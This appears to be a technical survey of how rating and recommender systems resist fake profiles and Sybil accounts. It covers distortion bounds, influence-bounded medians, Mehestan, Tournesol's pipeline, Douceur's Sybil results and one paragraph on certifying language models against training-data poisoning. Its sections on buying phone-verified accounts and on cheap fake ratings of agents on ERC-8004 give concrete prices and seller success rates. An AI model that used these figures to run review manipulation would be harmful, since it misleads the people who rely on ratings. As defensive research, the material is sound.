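Their bound applies to *linear* methods. Such a method learns a probability for every possible complete set of ratings. Let H be the probabilities it would learn from the honest profiles alone, and F those from the fake ones. When the method learns from both, the result is the weighted average

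M = (1−ε)H + εF.

The method predicts a user's next rating using only the part of M that is consistent with the user's earlier ratings. *Distortion* measures how much the fake profiles change these predictions. For one prediction, it is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(P/Q), where P is the probability of a rating without the fake profiles and Q is the probability with them. It is zero if the two predictions are identical. For a user who has rated q items, the distortion is the average over those q predictions.

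The bound follows in four steps.

1. For any complete set of ratings x, M(x) is at least (1−ε)H(x), because the fake profiles can't contribute a negative amount.
2. H(x)/M(x) is therefore at most 1/(1−ε), so the divergence between H and M over complete sets of ratings is at most ln(1/(1−ε)).
3. This total equals the sum of the expected divergences when the ratings arrive one at a time. None of them is negative, so the first q add up to no more than the total.
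4. Dividing by q gives the average:

distortion ≤ (1/q) × ln(1/(1−ε)).

The fake profiles can contain anything, and the adversary may know all the honest ratings. For a user with 20 ratings, the limit is 0.005 when 10% of profiles are fake and 0.23 when 99% are.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most the square root of half the distortion. The table converts this bound into stars by multiplying it by four, the width of a scale from one to five stars.

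| Fake share | Distortion limit, 20 ratings | Change in stars, 20 ratings | Change in stars, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.23 | 1.36 | 0.61 |

Yan and Van Roy tested the idea on Netflix users' ratings of 500 films. They trained three recommenders on 4,000 honest profiles, added fake profiles until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total, and predicted the ratings of another 1,000 users. The fake profiles gave top ratings to half of the films and ordinary-looking ratings to the rest.

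One recommender was linear, and another, called naive Bayes, behaves like a linear method when it has enough data. Their distortion stayed below the theoretical limit at all three shares of fake profiles, while a method using the ten nearest neighbours had distortion far above it. The nearest-neighbour method also predicted honest ratings least accurately for users with long histories, so robustness didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system.

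The bound averages over imaginary users drawn from H, the method's own model of honest raters. If that model is poor, real users may see more distortion than the bound allows.

With the linear method in the experiment, a fake profile can gain a great deal of weight by rating many films. The method weights each stored profile by its agreement with the user and treats a missing rating as equally likely to be any number of stars. Suppose a fake profile has rated every film, and it matches 15 of a user's 20 ratings and is one star off on the other five. It then gets more than ten million times the weight of an honest profile that has rated none of those 20 films. On a site where most profiles are nearly empty, one such fake can outweigh 10,000 honest raters. The experiment didn't test this, because its fake profiles had as many missing ratings as the honest ones. Discarding surplus ratings, as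 Chen and colleagues do, would reduce the problem.

### Fake profiles that copy a taste group

The results of Wang and Xu, Klopp and colleagues, and Yan and Van Roy all limit an average error. An owner can promote one hotel to one group of guests without raising the average error much.

In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 honest raters, 10,000 hotels and ten taste groups, suppose the owner adds 20 profiles that copy the families' tastes but give one hotel five stars. Even if this raises the hotel's predicted rating by two stars for all 1,000 families, the root-mean-square error over the whole table is only 0.006 stars. For a targeted attack of this size, the part of Wang and Xu's bound that covers fake profiles is 0.036 stars, so the bound doesn't rule out such a shift. The bound of Klopp and colleagues doesn't rule it out either, since it averages over the same table.

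A linear method gives more protection if every profile is complete. Once a user is identified as having a family's tastes, the 20 fake profiles have 20/1,020, or 2%, of the weight. If families give the hotel three stars, the prediction rises by 0.04. To raise it by a full star, the owner needs 1,000 fake profiles, as many as there are families. That is 9% of all profiles, even though the shift affects only a tenth of the users and a single hotel. Yan and Van Roy state that their bound doesn't protect any particular product.

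### Recent attacks

Earlier research suggested that an attacker needed to control at least 1% of a platform's users to have a noticeable effect. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports effects with 0.05%, or 500 accounts instead of 10,000 on a platform with a million users. The attack uses fake profiles that combine the target item with another item that is easier to promote to the chosen users. The recommender learns to associate the two and starts to recommend the target as well.

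The *hit rate* is the share of targeted users who see the item among their top 20 recommendations. The table gives results for a factorization method when the fake accounts equal 0.1% of the users whose data the attacker has. An interaction is a purchase, a review or another sign of interest.

| Data | Interactions per item | Fake accounts | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
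| Amazon books | 8 | 10 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 5 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 34 | 15 | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 233 | 3 | 5.36% | 6.51% |

These effects are small in absolute terms. All the hit rates for books are multiples of 0.095%, or one user in 1,050, so 1.14% probably represents about 12 users. The result for films is also uncertain, because the hit rate without an attack differed by almost half a percentage point between two sets of runs.

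The number of accounts looks less surprising because ten fake accounts, though a tiny share of all users, outnumber the honest interactions with an average book. Chen and colleagues argue that in this situation the data can't show what honest users think. The targets were more popular than most items, however, so they may have had more honest interactions.

Yan and Van Roy's bound doesn't cover the recommenders in these tests. Even for a linear method, if 0.1% of profiles are fake, a user's predictions could change by up to 0.02 stars on average after 20 ratings. When a site chooses 20 books from more than 20,000, many have nearly equal scores, so a small change can put one on the list.

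Mao and colleagues gave the attacker half of the data from the same platform and didn't test the attack against the platform's full set of account checks and fraud detection. *Spattack* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks for needing even more data, in some cases every user's complete history. But *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that tests with impractical attacks can make recommenders look safer than they are. Its fake profiles include generated review text as well as ratings, so using review text doesn't automatically protect a recommender.

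### Certified defences

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that covers every possible attack up to a certain size. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first one for recommenders. It trains many small recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and recommends the N items they choose most often. When fake users are few, most samples contain none. The proof guarantees that at least a certain number of the N items stay on a user's list, whatever ratings the fake users give.

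An item is safe if its share of the votes exceeds that of its rivals by a large enough margin. For n honest and m fake users, the simpler of the two conditions in the theorem requires a margin of roughly

exp(ms/n) − 1

among the small recommenders whose samples include the user. One of the test data sets, MovieLens-1M, has 6,040 users. With samples of 200, the required margin is about 3 percentage points against one fake user, 40 against ten and 95 against twenty. Samples of 50 reduce the last figure to 18 points, but each recommender then has less data to learn from.

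The guarantee covers attacks that try to spoil recommendations in general, but it protects much less against an owner who wants to promote one item. Even if it ensures that nine out of ten recommendations stay the same, the owner's item can take the remaining place on every user's list.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies language models against more specific attacks by calculating how many training examples an adversary would have to corrupt to make a model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. In one test, it certified an AI agent's tool use with 0.5% of the training data corrupted. For a recommender, the equivalent would be the number of fake accounts needed to put a chosen item on a user's list.

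## What protects an item that few honest raters have scored?

Suppose 1% of a site's million accounts are dishonest. If they chose hotels the way other guests do, about 1% of each hotel's ratings would be dishonest, and its mean on a five-star scale could shift by at most about 0.04 stars. But all 10,000 can rate the same hotel. If that hotel has 200 honest ratings, 98% of its ratings would then be dishonest. Just over 200 dishonest accounts, or 0.02% of the site's total, would be enough to make up a majority of its raters.

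A guarantee that assumes a limit on the share of dishonest raters therefore protects an item only if that limit holds among the item's own raters. Many items on a large platform have few honest ratings or none. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single dishonest rater fully controls the median of an item that no honest person has scored, and looks for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the share of dishonest raters.

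### A limit on each rater's influence

A rule has an *influence bound* of L if removing everything one rater has submitted never changes any item's score by more than L. Removing m raters one after another then changes a score by at most mL. So m dishonest raters can't shift an item's score by more than mL, however few honest raters have scored it.

On an unbounded scale, one rating can move the mean any distance. On a five-star scale, one rating among N can move it by at most 4/N stars, which is less than 0.1 once an item has more than 40 ratings. But the first rater sets the score alone, and the second can move it by two stars.

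The median has no influence bound, even on items with many ratings. At the divided restaurant, three false fives moved the median by four stars, and Allouah and colleagues show that one rater can be enough. If the raters are split evenly between two scores, one more rater decides which of the two is the median, however many raters there are.

### Tying the median to a default

The ordinary median is the score z with the smallest total distance to the ratings. The *quadratically regularized median* adds a penalty for moving away from a default score. With ratings measured from that default, it is the z that minimizes

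z²/(2L) + sum of |z − rating|.

The penalty works like a spring that pulls the score back towards the default with a force of z/L. Each rater pulls the score towards their rating with a force of 1, however far away it is. The forces balance at

z = L × (number of ratings above z − number of ratings below z),

unless the score reaches a rating first and stops there.

With L = 0.1, a lone rater who reports 100 moves the score from 0 to 0.1. Ten raters could move it as far as 1, but if they all report 0.5, it stops at 0.5, and five of them would be enough to move it that far.

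The influence bound follows from the same balance. Suppose a new rater pulls the score up. As the score rises, the other raters' combined upward pull cannot grow, and it weakens if the score passes some of their ratings. The spring therefore has to balance at most one extra unit of force, which takes a rise of at most L.

The table shows a hotel with 30 honest ratings of four stars and a growing number of false one-star ratings. The default is three stars and L is 0.1.

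| False ratings | Mean | Median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 2.64 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.50 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.13 | 1 | 1.0 |

Ten of the 30 honest raters are enough to hold the score at four stars against the spring, so the other 20 can offset 20 false ratings. Each further false rating lowers the score by 0.1 stars. The ordinary median stays at four stars until the 30th false rating, which lowers it by three stars at once.

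The rule also helps when honest raters disagree. For the divided restaurant, which has 51 ones and 49 fives, the same three false fives move the regularized median only from 2.8 to 3.1.

### What new items pay for this protection

The spring also resists honest raters. A hotel that five guests have all rated five stars shows 3.5, and it needs 20 such ratings to reach 5. Five four-star ratings would also give 3.5, because the score depends only on how many ratings lie above and below it until it reaches them. A hotel with ten four-star ratings shows 4.0 and ranks above the one with five perfect ratings.

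Any rule with an influence bound has this cost, since n honest raters can't move a score further than nL from its value for an unrated item. Suppose the operator wants m dishonest raters to shift a score by at most η, and also wants honest raters to be able to move it by a distance D. The first aim requires L to be at most η/m, so the second requires

n ≥ D × m/η.

For η = 0.1 stars, D = 2 stars and m = 10, that is 200 honest raters. For the 10,000 accounts in the opening example, it is 200,000, and that hotel's 200 honest guests could move its score by only 0.002 stars. An influence bound stops a few accounts from having a large effect, but it isn't an adequate defense against an adversary who opens thousands of accounts.

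The bound also prevents jumps in scores, which could discredit a site, and helps protect privacy. If the operator adds random noise a few times larger than L to a score before publishing it, readers can learn little about whether any particular person rated the item.

### A mean with the same protection

Some methods need an average instead of a median. Allouah and colleagues construct an average with an influence bound, and they describe this construction as the hardest part of their design. Computing the average for an item with N raters takes three steps.

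1. Compute the regularized median with L/4 in place of L.
2. Move every rating that is more than LN/4 away from this centre to exactly that distance.
3. Average the results.

The range of permitted values is narrow when an item has few raters and widens as more people rate it. Adding a rater can change the average in three ways. First, the range widens by L/4 on each side, which moves the average by at most L/4. Second, the centre of the range moves by at most L/4, which moves the average by at most the same amount. Third, the new rating can differ from the current average by up to twice the permitted distance from the centre, or LN/2, and averaging divides this by about N, which leaves L/2. Together, these effects change the average by at most L.

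If all ratings lie within a distance Δ of the default, the rule gives exactly the plain mean once N reaches 8Δ/L. On a five-star scale with a default of three and L = 0.1, that takes 160 raters. The operator doesn't have to know Δ, so the rule also works on unbounded scales such as ERC-8004's. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring the mean of that protocol's most-rated agent down to zero. With a default of 0 and L = 1, the same rating would lower this rule's score by only about 0.25, assuming most of the agent's 1,552 ratings are close to 100.

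### Raters with different scales

People also use rating scales differently. *Secure stats*, a slide deck from Calicarpa, a company to which one of the paper's authors belongs, includes a joke about Parisian reviewers who always complain and Marseille reviewers who always exaggerate. Such habits may average out over hundreds of raters, but an item with five raters can get a low score just because three of them are complainers.

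Allouah and colleagues prove that an obvious remedy, stretching each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, can fail completely even if every rater is honest and they all agree. Suppose 1,000 hotels have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and every rater has visited hotel 1, hotel 2 and one other. After stretching, a rater whose third hotel was hotel 3 has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, while a rater whose third was hotel 1,000 has 0, 0.001 and 1. Every hotel from 3 to 1,000 gets the top score of 1.

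The theorem covers any method that rescales each rater's scores separately and then combines them with a mean, a median or a regularized median, under mild conditions such as treating all items alike. In an example like this one, the correlation between such a method's results and the items' true qualities falls to zero as the number of items grows.

A method that works on sparse ratings therefore has to compare raters with one another, which lets dishonest raters affect how the site interprets honest people's scores. For example, they could try to shrink the differences between an honest rater's scores until that person seems to have no preferences.

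### How Mehestan finds a common scale

*Mehestan*, the paper's method, limits this influence at every step. Its name comes from an early parliament in Asia.

1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare the gaps between scores. If Ana and Ben have both rated the same two hotels and Ben's gap between them is twice Ana's, this counts as Ben's vote for doubling Ana's scale. The clipped mean of all such votes gives Ana's scaling factor.
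3. Compare the levels of the rescaled scores on shared items in the same way, and use a clipped mean to decide how far to raise or lower each rater's scores.
4. Take the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

One of the paper's examples has four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters score the first three items, each one point too low. The other half score the last three, doubling each true score and adding two points. The table shows each step of the method for both groups, assuming enough people have rated that the clipped mean equals the plain mean.

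| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harsh group, as reported | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Doubling group, as reported | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Harsh group, stretched | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Doubling group, stretched | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Harsh group, adjusted | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | |
| Doubling group, adjusted | | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After stretching, both groups have the same gap of 0.67 between items 2 and 3, so all scaling factors are 1. Their levels still differ by 0.33, and the method shifts each group's scores halfway toward the other's. The groups then agree on both shared items, and the final scores have the same proportions as the true ones.

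Allouah and colleagues call this property *sparse unanimity*. They prove it when all raters agree apart from their use of the scale, every two raters share at least two items that each of them scored differently, and each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

raters, where the gaps are the differences between items' true scores. In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so L = 0.1 requires 1,280 raters per item. The requirement should probably be seven times higher, because the method uses L/7 inside each step and the proof uses L. The condition is also very cautious. In the example, 164 raters in total are enough.

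The method uses L/7 because a dishonest rater can change a score in three ways, by up to L/7 through other raters' scaling factors, up to 5L/7 through the adjustment of levels and up to L/7 through the final median. These add up to at most L, and this limit also applies to items that the dishonest rater never scored.

If the honest raters meet the conditions by themselves, adding m dishonest ones moves each score by at most mL from the correct answer. The theorem guarantees only that the final scores span at least 1, so with L = 0.1, ten dishonest raters might move an item across the whole range. Lowering L to 0.01 would limit them to a tenth of that range, but the method would need ten times as many raters.

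### Tests with simulated raters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated raters and 300 items. They compared it with the median of the raw ratings and with the median after stretching each rater's scores separately, measuring how closely each method's results correlated with the true scores. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The honest raters agreed about the items but used different scales. Half of them never rated the best fifth of the items, and the other half never rated the worst fifth.

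The raw median did badly throughout. Without dishonest raters, Mehestan recovered the true scores once people had rated enough items, but stretching each rater's scores separately did not. Separate stretching did better when ratings were very sparse, because few pairs of raters had enough items in common for Mehestan to compare them. Setting L to 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate than using no influence bound.

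The researchers then added dishonest raters who all submitted the same random scores for every item. Each honest rater had scored only about 8% of the items. If 10% of 150 raters are dishonest, an average item has 15 false ratings and about 11 honest ones, so the dishonest tenth supplies 58% of its ratings. Mehestan without an influence bound did poorly in this test, and the version with L = 0.1 did much better.

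Submitting random scores is a mild attack. An adversary who can see the honest ratings could choose which items to push and which raters' scales to distort, and the experiments don't show how much accuracy would remain. Against such an adversary, only the limit of mL applies.

### Agreement by a majority

Sparse unanimity is a weak requirement because real raters rarely all agree. A stronger one would be that the rule recovers any preferences that a majority of sufficiently active raters share. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with an influence bound can meet this stronger requirement when ratings are sparse.

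If they are right, an operator has to choose between the two guarantees. A rule that always follows the majority must sometimes let a few raters change a score a lot, as the median does at the divided restaurant. Mehestan avoids such jumps, but when honest raters disagree, it guarantees only that each rater has limited influence.

### Solidago and Tournesol

Tournesol is a research project in which volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones more people should see. Its browser extension adds the recommendations to YouTube's home page and lets people compare videos they have just watched. Tournesol lists 1,968 users of the Firefox version. A few thousand people cannot rate all of YouTube, so most videos will have few raters or none.

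Tournesol computes its scores with the open-source software Solidago. The software first estimates how trustworthy each account is, using email domains and users who vouch for one another. It then turns each person's comparisons into scores, sets each person's weight on each video, puts the scores on a common scale with Mehestan, and combines them. Tournesol's *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance* (2023) includes simulations that anyone can rerun, one of which tests resilience to untrustworthy users.

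In Tournesol's standard settings, *DefaultPipeline*, Mehestan has an influence bound of 0.1 and bases the common scale on at most 100 raters. This limit greatly reduces computation, since comparing every pair of raters on every pair of items would take up to a trillion steps for 1,000 raters and 1,000 items. The last step uses a regularized quantile, which works like the regularized median but can be set to a point other than the middle of the sorted list.

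Dishonest raters can be a small share of a platform's accounts but a large share of one item's raters, so Solidago sets weights item by item. It gives accounts some weight beyond what their trust justifies, so that newcomers count for something, but it caps the total of this extra weight on each item. The default cap is 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the item's raters. On an item with 200 fully trusted raters, accounts with no trust therefore have a combined weight of at most 22, however many there are.

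Under a regularized median, a rater with weight w pulls on the score with force w, so the influence bound becomes wL. With L = 0.1, untrusted accounts could move an item that no trusted person has rated by at most 0.2, however many there are. If the 200 trusted raters all give four stars and the default is three, untrusted accounts with a total weight of 22 don't move the score at all, because ten trusted raters offset the pull toward the default and the other 190 outweigh the untrusted accounts. These figures assume that the adversary controls no trusted accounts. Each one it obtains adds its full weight to the attack and raises the cap on untrusted weight by a tenth of that amount.

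## Why does a guarantee for a fixed dishonest share fail when accounts are cheap?

A guarantee that tolerates 10% dishonest raters is useful only if something keeps their share at or below 10%. But ε counts accounts, not people, and the adversary decides how many accounts to open. *Sybil accounts* are accounts that one party controls and presents as separate raters. Solving ε = m/(n+m) for m gives the number needed to reach a given share:

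m = nε/(1−ε).

Suppose a hotel has 40 honest ratings with a mean of three stars. Five false accounts make up 11% of the raters, which is enough to void a guarantee that tolerates 10%. Forty false five-star ratings raise the mean to four, and with 41 accounts the adversary can set the median to any rating. Limiting how often each account can rate doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary can open more accounts. Prost (2026) notes in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that such limits work only if identities cost something.

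### What an account costs

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account. Sellers of throwaway numbers receive these codes on a buyer's behalf for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of this service's price across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table applies average prices from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* to the hotel with 40 honest ratings.

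| Verification | Average price | Five accounts | 41 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK number | $0.10 | $0.50 | $4.10 |
| US number | $0.26 | $1.30 | $10.66 |
| Australian number | $3.24 | $16.20 | $132.84 |
| Japanese number | $4.93 | $24.65 | $202.13 |
| Amazon account, all countries | $0.12 | $0.60 | $4.92 |
| WhatsApp account, all countries | $1.02 | $5.10 | $41.82 |

An adversary with a verified account still has to get a review published. Verification can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large seller and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. If the adversary also has to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate makes each account almost five times as expensive. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms now block many virtual numbers, but they can't easily tell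 a seller's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

The adversary may also have to write text and avoid the site's fraud detection. The price of fake social media comments gives a rough idea of what a complete service costs. According to a 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge, about €10 buys 200 of them, or five cents each.

### A breakdown point as a price

Let c be the cost of one account and ε* an aggregate's breakdown point. To break the aggregate, the adversary has to spend slightly more than

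c × n × ε*/(1−ε*).

The median has a breakdown point ε* of one half, so breaking it takes as many fake accounts as there are honest ratings. This costs c × n, where c is the price of an account and n is the number of honest ratings. Breaking a trimmed mean that drops 20% at each end costs a quarter as much. At $0.12 per account, breaking the median of 40 honest ratings costs about $5, and breaking the median of 4,000 costs about $480.

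Switching from this trimmed mean to the median multiplies the attacker's cost by four, while requiring a Japanese phone number instead of a US one multiplies it by 19. An operator may therefore gain more by raising the price of accounts than by improving the aggregate.

On a star scale, a damaging attack can cost much less than the formula predicts. At the restaurant that divided its guests, three fake five-star ratings moved the median from one star to five. At $0.12 per account, that attack would cost $0.36.

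### How the guarantees weaken

The next table shows the hotel with 40 honest raters as the adversary buys more accounts. The list column gives 1/α, rounded, which is the number of groups of 40 that all the accounts, honest and dishonest, could form. The last column gives the most that m dishonest raters can shift a score under an influence bound of L = 0.1 stars.

| False accounts | Cost at $0.12 each | Dishonest share | Largest shift of the mean | Answers in a list | Influence limit, mL |
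|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.60 | 11% | 0.4 stars | 1 | 0.5 stars |
| 40 | $4.80 | 50% | 2.0 stars | 2 | 4 stars |
| 360 | $43 | 90% | 3.6 stars | 10 | 36 stars |
| 3,960 | $475 | 99% | 4.0 stars | 100 | 396 stars |

The median's guarantee ends abruptly once false accounts outnumber honest ones. The influence bound weakens steadily with each false account. At 40 accounts it reaches four stars, the full width of the scale, and no longer limits anything. Lowering L would keep the bound useful against more false accounts, but it would restrict honest guests just as much.

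A list of possible answers helps only when people have rated many items. In that case, the list's length grows in proportion to the total number of accounts, and the best answer on it becomes less accurate as accounts are added. The number of trusted ratings needed to choose from the list grows much more slowly.

Yan and Van Roy's limit for recommenders also weakens slowly as false profiles are added. Going from 40 false profiles to 3,960 raises the limit by a factor of only 6.6.

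### A registry where ratings cost less than a cent

On ERC-8004, the registry for AI agents, anyone can create an account, and posting a rating costs only a transaction fee. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by funding a new account. Xiong and colleagues measured the costs on three blockchains and looked for groups of accounts first funded by the same source.

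| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding doesn't prove that reviewers are dishonest, since a company might fund accounts for its genuine users. But many of the flagged groups also showed the repeated scores and tags. If all the flagged ratings are false, the dishonest share is above 90% on two of the three blockchains, and most rated agents there have no honest score for a guarantee to protect.

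Xiong and colleagues also calculated the effect of limiting the registry's ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent would need one more top rating to bring its mean to 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents would need five or fewer. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating.

They recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean. At Base's prices, though, outvoting an agent's honest ratings would cost less than the $0.70 until the agent had about 259 of them. The adversary may not even need new accounts, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. The researchers therefore also want to limit the influence of each *principal*, the person or organisation behind a group of accounts, and to make influence cost more when more money is at stake.

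Another recommendation is to require proof of a real transaction, which at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain lacked. This makes fake ratings more expensive only if the adversary can't get the money back. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for agent marketplaces, points out that an adversary can pay itself, and so defeat rules that count payments or add up spending while paying only the transaction fees. A hotel owner who books their own rooms also gets most of the money back.

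### Why a site can't verify that accounts are separate

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asks how a computer can tell whether two strangers on a network are different parties. It can rely on a trusted agency, test the strangers itself, or let parties it has already accepted vouch for them. He shows that the last two methods fail under realistic conditions.

A test has to be a task that one party can't do twice at the same time. For example, a site could send every account a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. This test has two weaknesses.

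1. An adversary whose computer is 100 times as fast can solve 100 puzzles in time and open 100 accounts. The site can't make the puzzles harder without excluding honest people with slow computers.
2. If the site doesn't test all accounts simultaneously, even a slow computer can solve one puzzle after another and open any number of accounts. A site that accepts new members every day can't test everyone simultaneously.

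A test of storage space avoids the second problem, because the site can keep asking each account for parts of the data it gave that account to store. But the test only works if the data permanently fills most of the member's disk.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a site accepts any account that ten members vouch for. An adversary with ten accepted accounts can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Timing also matters. If 1,000 honest members each choose when to test newcomers, an adversary with a single slow computer can divide them into 100 groups of ten and show each group a different account. The adversary has to pass only one group's tests at a time, and each group vouches for the account it tested, so the adversary ends up with 100 accounts.

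If each dishonest party can hold g accounts and each honest party holds one, a system that tolerates a share φ of false accounts tolerates only about φ/g of dishonest parties. With g = 100, a 10% tolerance for false accounts becomes a tolerance of about 0.1% for dishonest parties. The median fails when half the accounts are false, and one dishonest person for every hundred honest ones is enough to reach that limit.

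The remaining option is a trusted agency, and Douceur warns that systems often depend on one without acknowledging it. A site that allows one account per internet address relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and an unrelated technical change can remove the protection. Text-message codes similarly rely on phone companies, which issue numbers to connect calls and have no reason to limit each person to one.

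### Why treating all accounts alike fails

A site could instead use the links between accounts, such as who has endorsed or traded with whom, to decide which accounts to trust. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no *symmetric* rule of this kind is immune to Sybil accounts. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the accounts' names.

The adversary opens one false account for every account in the network and links them in the same pattern as the originals. The network then has two identical halves. Swapping the names of the two halves leaves the pattern unchanged, so every false account must have the same score as its original. The adversary therefore owns an account that ties with the most trusted member, without any link from an honest person.

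An adversary may not need a whole copy. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric rules remain vulnerable even if an adversary can add only one account. PageRank is an example. It scores web pages by following an imaginary visitor who clicks on random links and, at each step, has about a 15% chance of jumping to a random page instead. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with one extra page, because the visitor keeps going back and forth between the two.

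One proposal is to score a page by the probability that the visitor reaches it before the first jump. A page's own links then can't raise its score, but false (Sybil) pages still can if the visitor is equally likely to start on any page. If an adversary creates as many false pages as there are honest ones, each with a single link to the adversary's main page, half of all visits start on a false page. Of those, 85% reach the main page at the next step, so its score is at least 0.42. With nine false pages for every honest one, the score is at least 0.76.

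If the visitor starts only from a fixed set of trusted pages, the false pages gain nothing in this way. Such a rule is asymmetric because the ranking depends on which pages the operator trusts. Hopcroft and Sheldon also consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strict, since it requires that nobody can ever improve their rank with Sybil accounts. A rule that fails this standard can still limit the damage.

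The mean, the trimmed mean and the median are symmetric, meaning they ignore who gave which rating. To do better, the operator has to weight some raters more than others, based on something the adversary can't copy.

Asymmetry isn't always enough. Some rules treat trust as a flow from a trusted account through a network of links with limited capacity. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that under such a rule no Sybil account can score higher than its owner, but the Sybil accounts' total score can still grow without limit. If a site weights ratings by these scores, that total determines the accounts' combined influence.

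### The cost of distrusting newcomers

An operator can also ignore new accounts until they have earned some trust. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much honest newcomers lose as a result. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share x of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

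If players can't change their names, everyone can cooperate, because others will punish a known cheat in the next round. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players could all agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. A more stable arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with veterans, while veterans cheat newcomers with probability q. The following four steps calculate the resulting loss for a large population where mistakes are rare.

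1. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 extra point, and is still in the game in the next round with probability 1−x.
2. After taking a new name, the cheat meets a veteran with probability 1−x and loses 2 points whenever dues are payable. A veteran who kept their name would meet a newcomer with probability x and could gain 1 point in dues. Starting again therefore costs q × (2(1−x) + x) = q(2−x) points.
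3. Cheating doesn't pay if (1−x) × q(2−x) is at least 1, so q must be at least 1/((1−x)(2−x)).
4. Each payment of dues wastes 1 point, because the pair gets 1 point in total instead of 2. This happens x(1−x)q times per player per round, so the average loss is x/(2−x).

If 10% of players leave each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers 58% of the time, and the population loses 5.3% of what full cooperation would give. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. The loss grows with the share of players who leave, so distrust of newcomers does the most harm on sites where many people write only one or two reviews. It also makes new hotels wait longer for a meaningful score if their first guests are mostly new to the site.

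Charging for accounts makes the dues explicit and avoids mistreating newcomers, but the same fee affects people differently. In an example from the paper, some players are wealthy and care about money only a hundredth as much as the others. With x = 0.1, the fee has to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and starting again with a new account. The whole game is worth only 10 to a poor player, so that fee excludes all the poor players. Rating sites have the same problem, because a hotel owner may gain far more from a false account than a guest gains from posting an honest review.

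### Identity checks and rented accounts

Checking identities can bring ε closer to the dishonest share of people. The University of Cambridge attributes the high price of account verification in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. But these rules protect a site only if it refuses phone numbers from other countries. A Facebook account registered in Russia, where verification costs $0.08 on average, can post about US elections without most users noticing where it was registered. In 2025, the UK outlawed SIM farms, which use banks of SIM cards to obtain verification codes. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but continued to sell those of other countries.

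Identity checks also discourage honest people, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick propose a way to check identities without revealing them to the site. An intermediary verifies who someone is and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signature shows the site's operators that each pseudonym belongs to a different person, but not which person. The intermediary could still guess who owns a pseudonym that first appears soon after a request, so users have to wait a random time before using theirs. Everyone must also trust the intermediary to give each person only one pseudonym, so the intermediary is the kind of central authority that Douceur considers necessary.

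Proofs of personhood aim to show that an account belongs to a unique person, without necessarily showing which one. Prost mentions "pseudonym parties", which people have to attend in person. If all the parties happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, which satisfies Douceur's requirement to test everyone simultaneously. However, every honest rater has to attend one.

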